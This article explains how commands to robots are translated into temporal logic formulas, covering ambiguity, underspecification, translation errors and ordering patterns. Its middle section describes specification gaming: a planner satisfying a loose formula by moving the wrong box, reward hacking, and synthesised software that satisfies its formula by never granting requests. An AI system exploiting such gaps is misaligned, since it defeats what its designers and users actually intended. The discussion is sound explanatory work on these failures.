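# Ambiguous and underspecified commands in translation to formal task specifications

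## From a command to a temporal logic formula

Translation to a formal task specification turns an ordinary command, such as "pick up the red box and place it in storage", into a logical formula that software can plan with and check. Robotics researchers mostly use linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for verifying computer programs. LTL is attractive because an algorithm can take a model of the robot and a formula and compute a controller that is guaranteed to satisfy the formula on every run. However, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* that somebody has to write the formula, and most users lack the training. Language models now write many of these formulas.

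A command may have two sensible readings, or may leave out an order, a priority or a safety condition. A formula, however, has one exact meaning, and the robot may violate any constraint that the formula omits. Some systems keep several formulas, while others ask the speaker or decline to act. All of these methods depend on how a formula sorts the robot's runs into acceptable and unacceptable ones.

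### Propositions, traces and operators

Take a robot that moves between a kitchen, a lab and a store. Three propositions give its place: kitchen, lab and storage, the last true when the robot is in the store. A labelling function assigns to each state of the robot the set of propositions that hold there, so one run of the robot produces a sequence of such sets. That sequence is a trace:

{kitchen}, {}, {lab}, {}, {storage}, {storage}, …

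The empty sets are the moments when the robot is in the corridor. Standard LTL uses infinite traces, so once the robot has finished and parked, its last set repeats forever. Some work on robots uses finite runs instead, and *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (2016) proposes a truncated version of the logic for them.

Formulas combine propositions with the usual connectives (¬ for not, ∧ for and, ∨ for or, → for if-then) and with four temporal operators.

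| Formula | Holds at a step if | At the first step of the trace above |
|---|---|---|
| F lab ("eventually") | lab holds now or at some later step | true |
| G ¬storage ("always") | the robot is outside the store now and at every later step | false |
| X lab ("next") | lab holds at the next step | false, the next step is the corridor |
| ¬storage U lab ("until") | lab holds now or later, and the robot is outside the store at every step before that | true |

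A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the trace's first step. X and U are the only basic temporal operators. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual derivations, in which F φ abbreviates "true U φ" and G φ abbreviates ¬F ¬φ.

"Eventually" includes the present moment, and U places no constraint on what happens after its right-hand side comes true, so the robot above can enter the store two steps after the lab and still satisfy ¬storage U lab. Both details cause trouble later. Operators also nest, and their order changes the meaning. G F kitchen requires the robot to keep coming back to the kitchen for ever, while F G kitchen requires it to go there at some point and never leave.

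LTL describes conditions that are true or false at each step. Signal temporal logic (STL) adds clock time and numerical quantities. If d is the robot's distance from its charger in metres, the STL formula F_[0,60] (d < 0.5) requires the robot to come within half a metre of the charger at some moment in the next 60 seconds. Because d is a number, the formula also has a margin, known as robustness, which is the largest value of 0.5 − d in the window. A closest approach of 0.3 metres gives a robustness of 0.2, and a closest approach of 2 metres gives −1.5. For G, the robustness is the smallest value in the window.

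### The red box, step by step

The red-box command comes from Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ConformalNL2LTL*, whose robot can move to a place, pick things up and put them down. The translation starts with the propositions. "Pick up the red box" gives pick_red_box, true when the robot has picked up that box. "Place it in storage" gives two more: storage, as before, and put_down, true when the robot sets down whatever it is carrying. The two have to hold together, since putting the box down elsewhere and then driving to the store would not do, so the second half of the command becomes storage ∧ put_down. The command sets no deadline, which makes it F(storage ∧ put_down). Finally, the robot must pick the box up before it can place it, so this goal goes inside the first one:

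F(pick_red_box ∧ F(storage ∧ put_down))

The English sentence has only "and" between its two halves. The order in the formula comes from common sense about boxes.

Here are two runs to test it on.

| Step | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | {kitchen} | {kitchen} |
| 1 | {kitchen, pick_red_box} | {kitchen, pick_red_box} |
| 2 | {} | {put_down} |
| 3 | {storage} | {storage} |
| 4 | {storage, put_down} | {storage} |
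| 5 onwards | {storage} | {storage} |

Run A satisfies the formula because pick_red_box holds at step 1 and both storage and put_down hold at step 4. In run B, the robot leaves the box in the corridor at step 2. It reaches the store, but storage and put_down never hold at the same step, so run B violates the formula.

### What a planner or a learner does with the formula

A planner first compiles the formula into an automaton, a small machine whose states record how much of the task is complete. The red-box formula needs three states: nothing done, box picked up, and finished. *Verifiably Following Complex Robot Instructions with Foundation Models* (Quartey, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that selects a path through the automaton from its initial state to its accepting state, then turns the condition on each transition into goal zones and no-go zones on the robot's map. The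 resulting plan satisfies the formula by construction. On complex instructions, the system succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 38% for a language model that planned directly and 38% for one that wrote code, so translating commands into logic first seems to help.

The guarantee covers only the formula. Suppose another box already stands in the store, and the robot drives faster without a load. The plan with the least travel time may then be to lift the red box, set it down again in the kitchen, drive over empty-handed, and lift and lower the box that was already there. This plan satisfies the formula because the robot picks up the red box and later puts something down in the store, and the formula does not tie put_down to the red box. A planner that minimises travel time would choose this plan over the one the speaker had in mind, because the formula treats all satisfying runs alike.

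Quartey and colleagues' example has a similar gap. The command is to take a green plush toy to a nearby whiteboard and to "watch out for the robot" standing in front of the toy. They first translate it into F(toy ∧ F(whiteboard ∧ ¬robot)). This formula requires the robot to be clear of the other one only at the moment it reaches the whiteboard, so it could brush past on the way. They describe the formula as a loose rendering, and a second stage adds the robot's skills. Their no-go zones may also restrict the route more than the formula requires, but then the protection comes from the planner's design.

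Reinforcement learning, where an agent improves by trial and error, works the same way with probabilities. In Jackermeier and colleagues' formulation, the only objective is for the agent's policy π to maximise the expected value of 1[τ ⊨ φ], which is 1 if the run τ satisfies the formula φ and 0 otherwise. *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* instead uses the robustness margin as the reward, so a run that narrowly violates the formula scores higher than one that violates it by a wide margin.

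One good reason to use a formula is that hand-set rewards can favor the wrong behavior. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, describe an agent with two routes to a goal. The first passes through a bad state for one step. The second avoids it, but with probability p the agent slips into a bad state it can never leave. If the aim is to reach the goal without touching a bad state, the second route is better for any p below 1. If the agent instead gets a reward of 1 at the goal and a penalty r for each step in a bad state, with later rewards discounted by a factor of 0.8 per step, the second route is better only when (0.8 − 4p)r > 0.64p. At p = 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 is enough. At p = 0.3, no penalty works, because the penalty applies at every step in the trap, so raising it lowers the expected return of the second route more than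 that of the first. An agent that maximizes the probability of satisfying the formula ¬bad U goal takes the second route in both cases.

A formula can express what was meant more exactly than a reward can, but an agent will pursue a badly chosen formula just as exactly. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes reward hacking as often a matter of an agent optimising its objective exactly as specified when the designers intended something else. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) shows that this can happen without learning, in software that an algorithm builds directly from a formula. In its example, a system should grant every request at the next step, on the assumption that the environment keeps sending requests forever and never repeats one before a grant. As a formula this is "assumptions → guarantee", and a system that never grants anything satisfies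 it. After the first request, the environment must either repeat the request or stop sending requests. Either breaks an assumption, and an if-then statement is true whenever its first half is false. The paper compares this to a football coach who promises to win if none of his players gets hurt, and then injures one of them himself.

### When two formulas mean the same

Two formulas are equivalent when exactly the same traces satisfy them. If the planner receives only the set of permitted runs, equivalent formulas specify the same task. Let a be "the robot is in the lab" and b "the robot is in the kitchen". F a ∧ F b and F b ∧ F a are equivalent because each requires a visit to both places, in either order. F(a ∧ F b) is a stricter task. Every trace that satisfies it also satisfies F a ∧ F b, but the trace {b}, {a}, {}, {}, … satisfies F a ∧ F b and violates F(a ∧ F b), because the robot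 visits the kitchen first and never returns there.

Formulas that look different can be equivalent. For example, F(a ∧ F b) ∨ F(b ∧ F a) is equivalent to F a ∧ F b, because whenever both visits happen, either one comes first or they coincide. Comparing formulas as strings would therefore treat these two as different, so Schön and colleagues use a program that compares the sets of traces that satisfy each formula.

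### How a language model writes the formula

The simplest method is to prompt a language model with the permitted operators, rules for naming propositions, a few worked examples and, finally, the new command. Quartey and colleagues prompt twice, once for an ordinary formula and once for a version whose propositions are robot skills. Sundarsingh and colleagues build the formula one symbol at a time. In each prompt, they include the rules, the examples, the command and the formula so far, and request the next operator or proposition. They continue until the model returns an end marker.

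The alternative is to fine-tune a smaller model on pairs of commands and formulas. Such pairs are scarce, so Pan, Chou and Berenson (2023), in *Data-Efficient Learning of Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translators*, started by generating formulas. They turned each formula into stiff but correct English by rule or by template, had GPT-3 paraphrase each sentence ten ways, and trained BART, a model with 406 million parameters, on the result. This reached 75% accuracy with at most 12 human annotations, and about 95% with large human-labelled datasets. The paraphrases may not always preserve the meaning, however. One source sentence tells the robot to go to the blue or the red room "to finally go to the yellow room", and a paraphrase says that to reach the yellow room "you must first go to" one of the others. The paraphrase seems to forbid an early visit to the yellow room, which the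 original does not clearly do, but the training data pairs both sentences with the same formula.

Pan and colleagues also restrict the model's output to grammatical LTL, which prevents malformed formulas but not incorrect ones. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, tested a software requirement that allows manual override except under two conditions, e and h. GPT-5 mini wrote G((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p), where a means that a control mode is active and p that override is permitted. When e or h holds, the left side is false, so the implication is true whatever the value of p. The formula includes both conditions but doesn't prohibit override when either holds.

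Current models do well on average. Schön and colleagues ran two of them once each on three benchmarks. Claude Opus 5.5 produced a formula equivalent to the reference for 91.0% of 678 robot commands and 97.2% of 599 commands to a mine rover, but only 74.0% of 1,992 sentences with nested formulas. GPT-6 Astra scored 88.5%, 96.2% and 73.3%.

Each of these scores relies on the assumption that a command has one correct formula, which the datasets make doubtful. Pan and colleagues pair "go to the green room, then go to the blue room" with (¬blue U green) ∧ F blue, which forbids the robot from entering the blue room until it has been to the green one. Schön and colleagues translate "visit street 5, then house 4" as F(street_5 ∧ F house_4), which lets the robot visit house 4 before street 5 as long as it returns afterwards. The two formulas give "then" different meanings, and a translator that follows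 one convention would score lower under the other.

Most translators return only one formula. Sundarsingh and colleagues criticize earlier systems for passing the model's output to the planner as ground truth. Yet the same model often produces a different formula on a second attempt. Newcomb and Ochoa had six models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, translate 15 software requirements five times each in separate sessions. Depending on the model, 63% to 83% of single attempts were correct, but two attempts by the same model at the same requirement matched only 37% to 67% of the time. GPT 5.2 had the highest accuracy and the lowest agreement between attempts.

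Those figures understate agreement because Newcomb and Ochoa compared the structure of formulas and counted equivalent formulas with different structures as disagreeing. Their inputs were software requirements, and the results may differ for spoken commands to a robot. Some of the variation is still real, but a user who receives a single formula sees none of it. The user also cannot tell whether other attempts would have differed because the command has two readings, because it leaves something out, or because the model made a mistake.

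## Ambiguity, underspecification and translation error

A command is ambiguous if it has two or more readings and the speaker means one of them. It is underspecified if it leaves out something that the formula or the planner must supply. A translation error is a formula that matches no reasonable reading of the command.

Ambiguity and underspecification are easy to confuse because both leave several possibilities open. Berry, Kamsties and Krieger (2003), in *From Contract Drafting to Software Specification*, distinguish them with two sentences: "Sue is visiting her cousin" and "We finally reached the bank". The first is underspecified because the cousin may be a man or a woman, but the hearer can understand the sentence without knowing which. The second is ambiguous because "bank" has no general meaning that covers both a riverside and a place that keeps money, so the hearer has to pick the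 meaning the speaker intended.

For a robot in a kitchen with two bowls, "Bring me a bowl" is underspecified, like "cousin". The single formula F(bring_bowl_1 ∨ bring_bowl_2) covers it, and the planner may take whichever bowl is closer. "Bring me the bowl" is ambiguous, like "bank". The speaker has a particular bowl in mind, so the right formula is either F bring_bowl_1 or F bring_bowl_2, but the text does not specify which.

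### How to tell them apart

A test for ambiguity uses two candidate formulas and a distinguishing trace, which satisfies one formula and violates the other. The tester describes the trace to the speaker. If she accepts or rejects it because of what she already meant, the command was ambiguous. If she replies that either outcome is fine, or that she hadn't thought about it, the command was underspecified.

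Linguists have a version that needs no speaker, the test by contradiction, which *Ambiguity, generality, and indeterminacy* describes as the best known test for ambiguity, though one with limits. A sentence passes if someone can truthfully both affirm and deny it of the same situation. If the robot is at a riverside with no branch office in sight, it is true both that it has reached the bank and that it has not. The sentence about Sue and her cousin fails because nobody can truthfully both affirm and deny it of the same situation. A distinguishing trace is such a situation for a command, since the robot obeys on one reading and disobeys on the other in the same run.

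A formula is a translation error if it is restated in plain words and nobody who knows the language and the situation accepts it as a possible meaning of the command. The speaker's own rejection isn't enough, because she may only be rejecting a reading that she didn't intend. *NILE* (2026) makes the same distinction for students' descriptions of formal languages. It calls a description ambiguous if it has more than one interpretation, and has a separate category for descriptions with a single, wrong interpretation.

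Polling readers can fail to reveal ambiguity. Berry and colleagues discuss a proposal to show a sentence to ten people and call it ambiguous if they disagree about its meaning, but object that an eleventh person may find another interpretation. Readers also often take the first meaning that comes to mind without noticing others, so all ten can agree on the meaning of an ambiguous sentence.

### Two readings of "while avoiding A"

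Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic*, work through the command "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A". Let A, B and C be true when the robot is in the region of that name. The avoidance can apply to C alone (the local reading) or to the whole task (the global reading):

- Local: F_[0,10] B ∨ (F_[0,10] C ∧ G_[0,10] ¬A)
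- Global: F_[0,10] (B ∨ C) ∧ G_[0,10] ¬A

Suppose that A lies between the robot and B. The robot enters A at second 3, leaves it at second 5, and arrives in B at second 6:

{}, {}, {}, {A}, {A}, {}, {B}, {B}, {B}, {B}, {B}

This run satisfies the local formula by satisfying its first half, F_[0,10] B, which places no condition on A. It violates the global formula because A holds at second 3. Every run that satisfies the global formula also satisfies the local one, and the two differ exactly on runs that reach B in time and enter A at some point during the ten seconds.

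The same command is also underspecified, because "or" lets the robot choose the destination. Both formulas preserve that choice. A translator that wrote only F_[0,10] B ∧ G_[0,10] ¬A would have removed it by requiring B and forbidding A.

The command arguably has a third reading. G_[0,10] ¬A keeps the robot out of A for the full ten seconds, even after it reaches B or C, but "while" could equally cover only the trip, which would be written ¬A U_[0,10] (B ∨ C).

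| Run | Local | Global | Until arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at second 3, B at second 6 | satisfied | violated | violated |
| B at second 4, A at second 7 | satisfied | violated | satisfied |
| A at second 3, C at second 6 | violated | violated | violated |
| C at second 6, never in A | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |

Fushimi and colleagues generate their candidates with a parser and fixed templates. The template for "avoid" always produces a G over the whole time window, so the candidates never include the until version.

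They also prompted ChatGPT to list the readings of five commands of this kind and compared its answers with readings that they had identified by hand. Of its 14 formulas, 11 matched. One of the failures concerned a command to reach B within 10 seconds "and then reach C within 15 seconds while avoiding A". ChatGPT wrote

F_[0,10] (B ∧ F_[0,15] (C ∧ G_[0,15] ¬A))

Here the avoidance starts when the robot reaches C. The robot may pass through A on its way from B to C, but must then stay out of A for 15 seconds after finishing the job. A speaker is very unlikely to mean that, so this is a translation error. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) lists other forms of translation error. A model may misuse the formal language, overreach, fit the formula to common cases, or omit part of the sentence.

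### Scope, reference and word meaning

The phrase "while avoiding A" is ambiguous in scope, meaning how much of the sentence it governs. *Taming Ambiguity in Natural Language Requirements* (Kamsties and Paech, 2000) gives an example of scope ambiguity that doesn't involve timing. An alert should go off for any aircraft that is non-friendly and on an unknown mission or able to reach restricted airspace in five minutes. If n stands for non-friendly, u for on an unknown mission and r for able to reach restricted airspace in five minutes, the condition is either n ∧ (u ∨ r) or (n ∧ u) ∨ r. A friendly aircraft that can reach restricted airspace in five minutes triggers an alert only under the second reading.

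Different ways of bracketing a sentence don't always give it different meanings, however. Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, in *nl2spec*, present "a holds until b holds or always a holds" as ambiguous, and want a person to settle the precedence of the operators. The two groupings are (a U b) ∨ G a and a U (b ∨ G a). Each formula is true if a holds until b eventually occurs, or if a holds forever, and is false otherwise. The formulas are therefore equivalent, so the sentence has one reading under these groupings, and the person's choice between them would not affect the meaning of the specification.

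Ambiguity of reference concerns which object a phrase picks out. In Kamsties and Paech's example, a cash machine takes a card and a personal code, and rejects the card "if it is not valid", where "it" could refer to either one. "The bowl" is a slightly different case when there are two bowls. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) mentions that people sometimes call "Jane's sister will come to visit" ambiguous when Jane has several sisters, and treats this as loose usage because the words have only one meaning. The loose usage is more practical for translation, because each bowl gives a different proposition and a different formula, and the speaker wants only one of them.

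Word meaning can cause just as much trouble. In another of Kamsties and Paech's examples, an alarm "is turned off" when the user presses two buttons. This could mean that the current alarm stops sounding or that the system stops raising alarms at all. In LTL, the first is roughly G(press → X ¬sounding) and the second G(press → X G ¬sounding), assuming that nobody switches the alarm back on. "Then" is also ambiguous, since the two datasets in the previous section translate it differently.

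### Vague words as missing numbers

"Come back soon" translates into F_[0,T] home, but the command doesn't specify T. "Slow down near the door" doesn't specify the speed limit or the distance that counts as "near". In *ClarifySTL*, Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026) sort vague requirements by the part of the STL formula they leave unspecified, which may be the time window ("soon"), the numerical threshold ("speed is high") or the logical connection ("speed > 50, brake activates", with no "if").

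Requirements engineers, who write down what a system should do before anyone builds it, have long tried to separate ambiguity from other kinds of imprecision. In Kamsties and Paech's scheme, an ambiguous requirement has a discrete number of interpretations, has no general meaning that covers them, and cannot be used until someone clarifies it. A vague requirement has a continuum of interpretations, a general meaning that covers them all, and borderline cases. For example, if a group of 100 people counts as small, it is hard to argue that a group of 101 does not. They call a requirement general if the writer could make it precise on request, as when "hostile elements" can be specified by listing wind, rain and so on.

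Berry and colleagues use a more practical criterion, calling a requirement vague if it is unclear how to measure whether the system fulfils it. *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) similarly argues that, although engineers complain that nobody knows how to implement a vague requirement, the bigger problem is that the customer cannot tell whether the finished system satisfies it.

The terms are not settled. Kamsties and Paech's own broad definition of ambiguity includes vagueness, and so does that of *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026), which studies code generation and attributes vagueness to omitted details. Its example is a function meant to return "the product of the digits". For 3526, one program multiplies all the digits and returns 180, while another multiplies only the odd ones and returns 15. The second interpretation is far-fetched, because someone who meant it would have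 had to forget the word "odd", which is more a speaker's mistake than a second reading of the sentence.

If vagueness is missing numerical content, it is a kind of underspecification, but one where the speaker still cares which number is chosen. Someone who says "soon" would object to three hours. The planner can often handle this by choosing a tight time bound, which makes the robot hurry but also satisfies every looser bound. A robot that returns within one minute has also returned within five. This does not work for "Wait a little before you come in", because the robot can come in too early or too late.

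### Hard cases

A speaker can leave a matter open and still reject some ways of settling it. Suppose the speaker of the avoid-A command expected the robot to go to C and never thought about the route to B. Then there is no fact about which reading she meant, and by the test above the command is underspecified. Yet if somebody describes the run through A to her, she may object at once, perhaps because A is a wet floor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "I ordered filet mignon", which leaves open whether the meat should be cooked. A customer who gets it raw will complain in a restaurant but not at a butcher's, and is unlikely to have considered the alternative in either place. Kamsties and Paech add that developers who notice a gap may take it for deliberate freedom, and that only the person who wrote the requirement can say whether it was.

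If the speaker is truly indifferent and would accept the robot's behavior under either reading, the correct formula is the disjunction of the two. For the avoid-A command, the disjunction is equivalent to the local formula, because every run that satisfies the global formula also satisfies the local one. Her sentence has two readings, but she doesn't mean one rather than the other, so her use of it counts as underspecified.

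Other sentences are ambiguous in writing but clear to someone who hears and sees the speaker. A pause after "reach B" probably shows whether the speaker means the local reading, and pointing at a bowl shows which one she wants. Kamsties and Paech define a requirement as ambiguous only if it has several interpretations even for a reader who knows the context. "Generate a dial tone" is unclear only to readers who don't know that national standards fix the frequency. Ambiguity therefore depends on what information the translator receives. A system that gets a transcript without the pause or gesture faces two readings where a bystander hears one, and the sensible remedy is to give it the missing context.

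Wording that seems clear can also turn out to be ambiguous when it is applied to a particular situation. Lawyers call this a latent ambiguity, as when the description of a property turns out to fit two properties. Similarly, "the bowl" becomes ambiguous when a second bowl appears on the robot's map.

Different readings of a requirement can also give the same result in some environments, which makes the ambiguity easy to miss. Berry and colleagues discuss a requirement to stop the pumps once the water in a tank "remains above 100 meters" for over four seconds. This could refer to the mean, median, root mean square or minimum level over the four seconds. In still water, all four are equal. With waves, measurements of 110, 110, 99 and 110 metres have a mean above 107 but a minimum of 99, so a system that uses the minimum keeps pumping. The software engineers assumed the minimum without noticing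 that they had a choice, and the water could become dangerously high. Berry and colleagues admit that they read the sentence the same way, because nobody had told them about the waves.

### One reference formula per command

Most benchmarks pair each command with one formula and count any translation that isn't equivalent to it as wrong. In the nl2spec study, five experts wrote 36 sentences they expected to be hard to translate and gave an LTL formula for each. Cosler and colleagues counted a translation as correct only if it matched what the expert had intended, even when the sentence was ambiguous. The best model, OpenAI's now outdated Codex, translated 16 of the 36 correctly (44.4%). Some of the 20 misses may have been sensible readings, but the score doesn't separate those from mistranslations.

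This could happen, for example, with an item that gives the consequence of b as "in the next step, c holds until a holds or always c holds". The reference formula is b → X((c U a) ∨ G c), but "in the next step" may apply only to the first alternative, which gives b → (X(c U a) ∨ G c). The trace {b}, {c}, {c}, … satisfies the reference formula because c holds forever from the second step on. It violates the second formula because a never holds and c does not hold at the first step. A translator that returned the second formula would score zero on this item, although the sentence allows that reading.

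*NeuroSTAR* (2026) examines four datasets of sentences and LTL formulas and reports that their weaknesses include ambiguous sentences and incorrect reference formulas. It argues that labelling one plausible interpretation as correct adds information that the sentence does not contain. Checking formulas for equivalence instead of comparing strings does not resolve the ambiguity, since *LTLGuard* (2026) scores its translations this way and still finds requirements with several plausible formulas that are not equivalent. It also finds an item in the nl2spec set that is not comprehensible English and whose meaning remains unclear even with the reference formula.

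STL benchmarks have the same weakness. Fang and colleagues identified 200 instances of ambiguity and 229 of vagueness in evaluation data from DeepSTL, and 283 and 166 in data from STL-DivEn. DeepSTL generated the formulas first and then turned them into English with templates, so each sentence's label is its original formula, which a reader cannot always recover from the sentence.

If a fifth of the commands in a benchmark had two equally plausible readings and only one was accepted, a translator that made no errors but chose between the readings at random would score 90% on average. Schön and colleagues' scores for current models don't distinguish errors from plausible readings that differ from the label. A model trained on the same labels could score higher just by learning which readings the annotators tend to choose.

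Fushimi and colleagues avoid the problem by trying to list every reading of each sentence and checking for both missing and unsupported formulas. This takes a lot of work, and they did it for only 12 sentences. The check also depends on the list being complete, and theirs omits the reading of the avoid-A command in which A must be avoided only until arrival.

### Ask, choose or repair

When a command is ambiguous, the system should ask the speaker, because only she knows what she meant. A better model can guess more accurately, but the text doesn't contain the answer. When a command is underspecified, any of the permitted choices will do, and the formula should keep them open for as long as possible, because the planner has information that the translator usually lacks, such as whether B or C is closer. Berry and colleagues report a similar argument by the computer scientist Joseph Goguen,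 who held that informal wording lets a project postpone decisions until the trade-offs are visible. A translation error needs to be repaired, through a better prompt, a second check or a different model. Asking the speaker would only make her choose between what she meant and something that nobody would mean.

This mapping is a reasonable default, but it has several exceptions. Some ambiguities don't need a clarifying question. A robot that follows the global formula satisfies both readings of the avoid-A command, and how the pump controller measures the level makes no difference in still water. But the cautious choice can fail. If C is too far away and the only ten-second route to B leads through A, the global formula has no solution while the local one allows the trip, so it is worth asking which reading was meant.

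Letting the robot choose freely is risky when the speaker has not thought about what her command leaves open. The robot should choose only outcomes she would accept, and the command does not list them. A default that most people share, such as cooking the steak, is often better than asking her or choosing arbitrarily.

The most serious difficulty is that a system has no direct access to what the speaker meant. It can only compare candidate formulas, which may disagree because the command is ambiguous or because the translation contains errors. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the candidate formulas can show up in their system as ambiguities that need clarification, although they expect the user's answers to remove them eventually. Formulas can also agree and still be wrong. Kamsties and Paech describe engineers who misinterpret an ambiguous requirement and write it down in a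 formal language, where it becomes "unambiguously wrong". Such a formula matches a reasonable reading that the speaker did not intend, so repairing the translator would not help.

Nor does a correct answer from the user guarantee a correct formula. In Fang and colleagues' main example, a signal x2 should decrease "for the next 30 seconds" if another signal, x1, exceeds 0.2 between seconds 10 and 150. The size of the decrease is missing, and the start of the 30 seconds is ambiguous. The user supplies the value 0.5 and explains that the period begins when x1 first exceeds 0.2. The system then produces

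F_[10,150] (x1 > 0.2) → G_[0,30] (x2 < 0.5)

As written, the 30 seconds begin at time zero. If x1 first exceeds 0.2 at second 100, the formula restricts x2 during the first 30 seconds and not at all after second 100. It also replaces a decrease of 0.5 with an upper bound of 0.5. The user has resolved both the vagueness and the ambiguity, so the incorrect formula is a translation error.

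## Ordering that a command with several goals leaves open

"Check the kitchen and the lab" gives a robot two goals without an explicit order. If the speaker doesn't care which room the robot checks first, the command is underspecified. If she wants the kitchen checked first and thinks she made this clear by mentioning it first, the command is ambiguous.

Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019), in *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, discuss an almost identical requirement, that a robot shall visit "the kitchen and the office". They collected 245 mission requirements from robotics papers and derived from them a catalogue of 22 patterns, each with a template formula. Four of the patterns for visiting places differ only in how much order they impose.

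### Four formulas for two places

Let a be true when the robot is in the kitchen and b when it is in the lab.

| Pattern | Formula | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Visit | F a ∧ F b | both rooms, in any order |
| Sequenced visit | F(a ∧ F b) | the lab at some point after a visit to the kitchen |
| Ordered visit | (¬b U a) ∧ F b | the same, and no visit to the lab before the kitchen |
| Strict ordered visit | (¬b U a) ∧ F b ∧ (¬a U (a U (¬a U b))) | the same, and only one visit to the kitchen before the lab |

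The last two formulas follow the templates in *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which adapted part of the catalogue for a system that translates navigation commands. Menghi and colleagues write the ordered visit as F(a ∧ F b) ∧ (¬b U a), which is equivalent because a robot that stays out of the lab until it reaches the kitchen, and does visit the lab, cannot visit the lab before the kitchen. The long part of the strict formula describes a robot that is outside the kitchen, then inside it, then outside it again until it reaches the lab.

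Four short traces separate the patterns. In each one, the robot parks in the corridor at the end.

| Trace | Visit | Sequenced | Ordered | Strict ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB: kitchen, lab | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| BA: lab, kitchen | yes | no | no | no |
| BAB: lab, kitchen, lab | yes | yes | no | no |
| A-elsewhere-A-B: kitchen, corridor, kitchen, lab | yes | yes | yes | no |

The strict formula implies the ordered one, which implies the sequenced one, which implies the plain visit formula. None of the reverse implications holds, and each of the last three rows gives a counterexample to one of them.

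Even experts can get the BAB row wrong. In Menghi and colleagues' example, a specialist wants the robot to visit the kitchen before the office and writes the sequenced formula, which still lets the robot enter the office first as long as it returns there after the kitchen. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) makes the same point about a kitchen and a fridge, and adds that replacing the inner F with XF doesn't help, because XF requires a later visit to the fridge but doesn't forbid an earlier one. The two datasets that differ on "then" also differ on BAB, since Pan and colleagues use an ordered visit and Schön and colleagues use a sequenced one.

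The formulas also allow both propositions to hold at the same time. Suppose "check" means getting a room into camera view, and the robot can see the kitchen and the lab from one doorway. The trace {a, b}, {}, {}, … satisfies all four formulas, even the strict one, because F and U both include the present step. A speaker who wants the kitchen checked before the lab comes into view needs the formula (¬b U (a ∧ ¬b)) ∧ F b.

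One of Liu and colleagues' test commands depends on this detail. The robot must stay away from a desk until it has been to a bookshelf, and away from the bookshelf until it has been to the desk. They list the command as unsatisfiable. The formula alone, (¬desk U shelf) ∧ (¬shelf U desk), can be satisfied if the robot reaches both at the same step. The command is impossible because the desk and bookshelf are in separate places on the map.

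How long a robot stays in a room can also affect whether it satisfies the formula. Menghi and colleagues' pattern for strict ordered patrolling contains G(a → X(¬a U b)). If a is the kitchen, a robot that spends two consecutive steps there violates the pattern, because the second step counts as a second visit. They offer a variant that applies only when the robot leaves the room. Liu and colleagues' strict formula avoids this problem because its middle phase can last any number of steps.

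### How the possible orders multiply

With two goals, there are three possibilities: kitchen first, lab first or either order. With more goals, a speaker may care about the order of some pairs and not others. Such a set of constraints is called a partial order. It has no cycles, and if x must come before y and y before z, then x must come before z. The last column of the table comes from *Number of partially ordered sets ("posets") with n labeled elements*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS).

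| Goals | Complete sequences | Partial orders |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 19 |
| 4 | 24 | 219 |
| 5 | 120 | 4,231 |

Three goals have 19 possible partial orders: one with no constraint, six with a single constraint, three that put one goal before the other two, three that put one goal after the other two, and six complete sequences.

The number of formulas is larger still, because "before" can have the sequenced, ordered or strict sense. Two goals give seven formulas. Three goals give 127 combinations if a sense is chosen separately for each direct constraint.

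The sequenced sense also has a problem with longer sequences, because a trace can satisfy each consecutive pair of goals without satisfying the whole sequence. Let c be true in the store, and take the trace lab, store, kitchen, lab. It satisfies F(a ∧ F b) because the robot goes to the lab after the kitchen, and it satisfies F(b ∧ F c) because the robot goes to the store after the lab. But it violates F(a ∧ F(b ∧ F c)) because the robot never reaches the store after the kitchen. A translator that handles a command pair by pair would therefore produce a weaker task than one that nests the whole sequence. Ordered visits don't have this problem because they compare first visits, so if the first visit to a comes before the first visit to b, and the first visit to b before the first visit to c, all three are in order.

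Most of the 219 orders for four goals are not plausible readings of any particular sentence. Take "check the kitchen, the lab and the store, then lock the front door". A listener would probably consider two: lock up after all three rooms in any order, or lock up after visiting the rooms in the order of the list. The first is a partial order, and one formula can express it without choosing a route through the rooms:

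F lock ∧ (¬lock U a) ∧ (¬lock U b) ∧ (¬lock U c)

A translator that can only produce a single chain of steps cannot leave the order of the rooms open, so it will add one.

*From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026) describes a planner that keeps the order of events partial while it checks a language model's formulas. The checker uses three truth values. It treats an event as having happened or not yet happened only when the partial order guarantees it, and otherwise leaves the value open. If a formula is false, the planner sends it back to the language model for revision. The paper proves that every rejected formula conflicts with every timing the partial order allows.

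Even with this guarantee, the checker can detect a wrong order but not an unnecessary one. If the order puts the lab strictly before the kitchen, a formula that requires the kitchen first contradicts it, and the checker may catch the error. If the order does not fix which room comes first, the same formula is true for some timings, so the checker must accept it.

### Why "and" can sound like "and then"

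P ∧ Q and Q ∧ P are equivalent in logic, but the English sentence "I took out my key and opened the door" describes a different sequence of events from "I opened the door and took out my key". Wilson and Sperber (1998), in *Pragmatics and time*, report that philosophers such as Strawson concluded from examples like this that "and" differs in meaning from ∧.

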